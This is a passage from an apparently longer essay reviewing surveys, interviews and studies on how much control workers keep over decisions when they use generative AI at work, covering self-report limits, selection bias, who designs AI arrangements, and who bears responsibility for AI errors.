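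This also changes how to read the gap between workers and experts. Workers may want more control than the technology requires, but they may also know more than the experts about the tasks, or less about AI. The popularity of H3 is ambiguous too. Workers chose an answer that read "Moderate Collaboration Needed", which is weaker than wanting an equal partnership that outperforms both person and AI, and people who are unsure tend to pick the middle of a scale. The question about handing the task over is a better measure of what workers want, because they were told to assume that the AI could do the job.

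Those workers rated tasks from their own jobs. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) instead asked the Swiss public about AI in seven kinds of decision. They surveyed about 1,500 people in early 2022 and about 1,500 in summer 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The survey distinguished four levels of control: a person decides alone, a person decides with AI assistance, an AI decides but a person can intervene, and an AI decides alone.

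Support for leaving decisions entirely to people rose from 18% to 26%. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven scenarios. Differences by education, gender and language region also widened.

Attitudes clearly hardened between the two surveys, but the surveys can't establish that generative AI was the reason. Everyone in Switzerland lived through the AI boom during those 17 months, so there was no comparison group. News coverage of AI also grew rapidly, and people may have been reacting to that more than to their own experience. The results are compatible with the workers' willingness to hand over tasks, because someone can want AI to do their paperwork and still object to an AI assessing their loan application.

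Even in 2023, about three quarters of answers left AI some part in the decision. Many people probably see a person deciding with AI assistance as a safe compromise. Yet the AI changed many decisions when BCG consultants and MIT Solve screeners worked this way. Surveys can show that people want a human to have the final say, but respondents may be assuming that the final say comes with real authority.

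### How much control people think they have

Early on, many professionals expected to keep control easily. In July 2023, Google researchers held three-hour workshops with 54 people from seven fields, including law, journalism, education and software development (Woodruff, Shelby and colleagues, 2024, *How Knowledge Workers Think Generative AI Will (Not) Transform Their Industries*). Participants mostly pictured generative AI as a tool for menial work, with a person reviewing the results. They generally did not expect the upheaval the media predicted, but they thought AI would intensify trends that already worried them: the loss of skills, less humane treatment of people, weaker connections between people, and disinformation.

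The participants correctly expected humans to review AI output, which became the usual arrangement, but they underestimated the work they would be reviewing. That same year, GPT-4 was already drafting strategy advice for the consultants in the BCG experiment. The workshops recorded expectations, which were not entirely spontaneous because participants had first heard the researchers explain how generative AI works and knew that Google was involved.

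A year later, people with practical experience also described themselves as in charge. Clarke and Joffe (2025) interviewed 17 people at 12 creative agencies in the United States and Canada about how they divide work with AI. One art director starts by telling ChatGPT to be a 35-year-old professional writer in the pharmaceutical field and gives it a document in the style he wants. Another, designing a physical installation, asks for something in the style of the architect Zaha Hadid, because asking for "a wavy building" gives a completely different result. Clarke and Joffe compare this to hiring, since the worker decides what kind of colleague the job needs, using knowledge of the client that neither the software nor a company handbook supplies.

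The division of labour changes after the first prompt. When the output is wrong for the client or not good enough, workers correct it and also change what they leave to the AI next time. Clarke and Joffe call this "boundary repair". The art director who asks for Hadid, for example, takes pieces from several images and combines them in Photoshop. Before AI, she had to find all the images herself. A label such as "augmentation" hides these changes, because the same person may give the AI a larger or smaller role from one day to the next.

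One consumer researcher in the study treats ChatGPT like "a really underpaid year one management consulting analyst" and calls herself a bit of a micromanager. When she analyses customer support tickets, she tells it to go line by line, sort every comment into one of five categories, and list the categories. Her instructions control the procedure closely, but the AI chooses the categories, and these determine which problems the company will see. If it groups complaints about late parcels and rude drivers under "delivery", readers of the summary may not notice that the drivers are a separate problem.

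The interviews suggest that people in these agencies often check the categories and change them, and she may well do the same. But her description of herself as a micromanager can't show whether the result follows her judgment or the AI's, just as the analysts' ownership ratings couldn't in the farm trial.

### What people say they do

Questions about behaviour are at least more concrete than questions about feeling in control. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described three real tasks, and the researchers kept 936 examples after removing vague and duplicate ones. For each task, respondents said whether they had thought critically, and how confident they were that the AI could do the task, that they could do it without AI, and that they could evaluate the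 output.

Respondents reported critical thinking in 555 examples, or 59%. They were less likely to report it when they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely when they had more confidence in their own ability to do the task and judge the AI's output. These associations held in a statistical model that accounted for the type of task and the respondent's age, occupation and general habit of reflecting on their work. The model also gave each respondent their own baseline, because everyone supplied several examples and one person's examples aren't independent evidence.

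People who trust an AI more may check it less, and this may be sensible. In the incentive models, a rational reviewer spends less effort on an AI that is rarely wrong. Microsoft Research, where most of the survey's researchers worked, also reports that people may review output more carefully when more depends on it. The survey can't separate justified trust from overreliance, because nobody graded the output.

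The relationship could also run the other way. Someone who checks an AI's figures and finds three mistakes will report both critical thinking and low confidence in the AI, even though the checking caused the low confidence. Lee and colleagues measured both at the same time, so they can't tell which came first. More critical thinking also doesn't guarantee better results, since the experienced tutors who wrongly overrode GPT-4 had presumably thought hard.

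The written answers are more informative about what "thinking critically" meant in practice.

| What people described | Respondents (of 319) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a goal before using the AI | 6 | Working out what they needed to learn about a piece of code |
| Writing or revising the prompt | 30 | Asking again for a picture about hand washing because the first had no soap dispensers |
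| Checking output against clear criteria | 125 | Running AI-written code to see whether it worked |
| Judging output by subjective standards | 77 | Asking whether advice was realistic on a social care budget |
| Checking the sources that the AI gave | 23 | Finding that a listed company had no such vacancy |
| Comparing output with other sources | 114 | Looking up the same facts elsewhere |

Most of these activities are oversight. Very few people mentioned setting goals. Licklider wanted to leave that task to people, and it is the one that can give them control of a judgment call before the AI responds.

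The figure of six is probably too low, however, because people may have set goals without thinking it worth mentioning. Lee and colleagues also began the survey with examples of critical thinking, such as checking the tone of an email, the accuracy of code and possible biases in data. These are all checks on finished output, so they may have prompted respondents to recall checks rather than goal-setting.

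Respondents generally reported that critical thinking took less effort with AI than without it. Their effort also shifted from finding information and producing text to verifying the AI's output and fitting it to the job. For example, a copywriter who used to write a product description now checks whether the AI has the measurements right and whether the text sounds like the client. Lee and colleagues call the remaining responsibility "task stewardship" because the person still has to make sure the whole job is done well.

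People who trusted the AI tended to report less effort. Those who trusted their own skills tended to report more, particularly in evaluating and applying the AI's answers, perhaps because someone who knows the subject can see more that needs fixing. But these comparisons depend on people's estimates of how hard the same task would have been without AI, and a person who hasn't written a report unaided for a year may not remember.

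Even when checking work is easier than doing it, there can be more checking to do. Wilmers and colleagues found at Anthropic that agents can write more than their users have time to read. An employee could then truthfully report both that each document took less effort than before and that overseeing the AI had become most of the job.

### What people can't or won't report

To say whether the AI influenced a decision, people have to compare their choice with the one they would have made without it, which they never saw. An honest procurement manager can say "I chose Supplier A because of the price" without knowing that the price seemed decisive only because the AI had listed it first. A coin toss like the one in the farm trial can solve this problem in a way that more detailed questions can't.

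Some employees also have reasons not to tell their employers how much AI helps them. Anthropic conducted 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude. 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, describes an interview with an executive who had discovered that employees didn't want to reveal how much time AI was saving them. They preferred to walk their dogs in the ten hours a week they had gained. An employer's survey at that company would have underestimated both how much work the AI did and how much control the employees had taken over their own time.

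Fear of monitoring could have the same effect. 虎嗅网 reports that some managers use AI-generated reports on workload and error rates to ask staff in real time why their efficiency has dropped. Employees who expect their answers to end up in such a report have an incentive to exaggerate how carefully they check. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that worries about jobs or surveillance may have kept some respondents from answering honestly, even though the researchers didn't work for the respondents' employers.

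These studies also leave out people who tried generative AI and gave up on it, though there are good reasons to study those who know the technology well. Lee and colleagues recruited only people who used generative AI every week, and 72% of them were under 35. Anthropic interviewed its own customers. In an earlier study, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 people.

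Suppose a company gives an AI tool to 100 employees. Forty stop using it because they feel it keeps overriding their judgment, and 45 of the other 60 say they remain in control. A survey of current users would find that 75% feel in control, but the figure is 45% among everyone who tried the tool.

Interviewing more users doesn't remove selection bias. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* presents interviews that an AI conducted with Claude users in 159 countries. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point, but these respondents were users who had accepted an invitation to talk to an AI about AI.

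Usage records have the same limitation. Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude use in one sample from the winter of 2024–25. Some of these occupations are presumably small, so the figure alone doesn't prove that their workers were underserved. But it suggests that heavy users are a poor guide to what other workers want from AI.

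Self-reports are much better evidence of what people want than of who controls a decision. If a designer says that she wants to keep drawing by hand, nobody can use a log of her behaviour to prove her wrong. If her employer had told her to use the AI, the log might record her using it even though she didn't want to.

### Who sets up the arrangement

Experiments usually don't show how a working arrangement with AI came about, because the researchers create it. In the studies at BCG and Gap, random assignment determined who could use AI or how. Outside experiments, someone at the company chooses the tool, decides which work it will do and tells staff what they may change, and researchers can use interviews to find out who made those decisions.

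*Humans in the Loop* (2026), a study from MIT, covered more than twenty companies in health care and life sciences, retail, finance and related industries, and manufacturing. Companies mostly aimed generative AI at three problems:

- **Bottlenecks.** Simple tasks pile up and keep people from more valuable work, so the company uses AI to speed them up.
- **The "cafeteria problem".** A worker has to collect advice from experts in several fields, so the company uses AI to predict what they would say, based on what they have written before.
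- **Learning curves.** Beginners take a long time over complex tasks, so the company uses AI to help them work as if they had more experience.

Each of these uses shifts influence differently. Using AI to speed up a routine task may not change who makes the important decisions. Using it to predict what the company lawyer would say is riskier, because she no longer sees the product plan and can't raise an objection that is missing from her old memos. The person using the AI may still feel they have consulted her. If an experiment measured only the quality of the plan, researchers would credit the AI for the advice and might never record that the lawyer no longer had a part in the decision.

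In the professional and technical jobs that *Humans in the Loop* examined, people increasingly supervised a process instead of carrying it out. The study compares this to the work of airline pilots and factory technicians, who have supervised automated systems for decades. Operators of nuclear power plants have interesting and well-paid work, while people who watch over industrial machines often earn less, and employers struggle to fill the posts. The term "human in the loop" would cover both a lawyer who investigates why an AI misread a contract, whose job is closer to the plant operator's, and one who skims hundreds of routine AI summaries, whose job is closer to watching over machines.

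According to the study, employees had considerable discretion over how they used the tools, and companies that faced similar problems chose different ways of using AI. This is evidence against the idea that the technology determines how companies use it. But discretion over how to use a tool is narrower than a say in whether to adopt it or what it is for. *Humans in the Loop* (2026) draws on interviews and workshops with more than fifty companies over three years. Its executive summary adds that employers have tended to buy tools from vendors instead of building their own. Employers can still customise the interface, but the vendor may have chosen the default ranking or the number of options on the screen.

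Anthropic's interviews include arrangements that management introduced and others that employees started. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, reports that when management imposed automation, employees sometimes feared for their jobs or worried about surveillance. Some experts resisted workflows that needed their knowledge to function. They may have feared the outcome that Raisch and Krakowski describe, in which experts train a system that then runs without them.

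In other cases, employees set up their own use of AI. 虎嗅网 describes a quality inspector at a chemical plant with no programming experience who used AI to build a program that monitors filtration rates. The inspector probably gained control by deciding what to monitor without waiting for a software department. Faisal reports that, of the roughly 100 AI-built tools the researchers could classify, about 80% automated work that people had previously done by hand, and only 20% replaced existing software. Some of these projects might count as pure automation under Anthropic's classification of conversations, even though the employee chose both the problem and the solution.

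The most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs. Some companies gave one person responsibility for an entire process. Others moved people to tasks that AI couldn't speed up as much, such as reviewing code, judging sales prospects and making strategic decisions. A person who runs a whole process may gain authority over it, but fewer colleagues may know enough to question the result.

The benefits mostly went to employers. 虎嗅网 reports that among the uses with a clear benefit, 55% increased a company's output, 19% cut its costs, and 7% directly benefited employees. Only 1% gave employees more rest. These are shares of examples from interviews, and Anthropic chose the companies for variety, so they don't estimate how benefits are divided across the economy. Employees who use AI to create free time also have a reason not to mention it, which would make employees' share of the benefits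 look smaller. Even so, the figures are a reminder that people can control each decision in their work without controlling what happens to the time saved.

### Who answers for errors

In most experiments, participants who make a mistake lose at most a bonus. In a company, someone has to deal with the error, and interviews show that it is often someone other than the person who used the AI. Anthropic's interviewees described "Claude grenades", long AI-generated messages that enthusiastic users send to their colleagues. One employee sent an IT team seven pages of instructions. The sender may have spent only seconds on a message that takes each reader many minutes to understand, so a study that measured only the sender's productivity would record a gain.

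At another company, the chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast relied on outdated assumptions. The company did have human oversight, but the checking fell to a senior executive, whose time costs more than that of whoever should have checked the forecast first. Experiments that give one person both the AI and the responsibility for its output can't show checking work moving from one person to another.

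*Humans in the Loop* describes the problem as a moral hazard, in which people take more risks because others bear some of the consequences. AI lets a worker quickly produce something that looks impressive but contains errors or hides a lack of understanding. The executive summary recommends holding workers accountable for what they produce with AI and testing them with occasional planted errors, much as Yin and colleagues propose. Accountability only helps if people know enough to find the mistakes, so the summary also warns employers not to treat AI as a substitute for subject expertise. It notes that users still have to supply the context and judge the results.

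In the creative agencies, responsibility to the client shaped the work from the start. The art director chose to have ChatGPT imitate a pharmaceutical writer because the client trusts him to make such decisions and will judge the agency by the result. Clarke and Joffe also describe workers adapting AI-generated templates to their own setting, partly to keep the client's trust. The client can't see whether a person or an AI wrote a line, but knows whom to call if it is wrong. Laboratory tasks rarely include a client, so they may underestimate how much care people take when a client relationship is at risk.

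虎嗅网 reports that some law firms now have junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together, so that juniors can build the judgment they once gained by writing drafts themselves. If a junior approves a flawed clause, the senior can explain why it would fail in court. Most of the pooled experiments lacked this kind of feedback, though the interviews don't measure whether juniors learn more this way.

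Responsibility can also lead people to turn down something that AI makes easy. The operations director of a large law firm considered using AI to build a recruitment dashboard in-house, but dropped the idea after realizing that although AI could write the program, someone at the firm would have to maintain and fix it.
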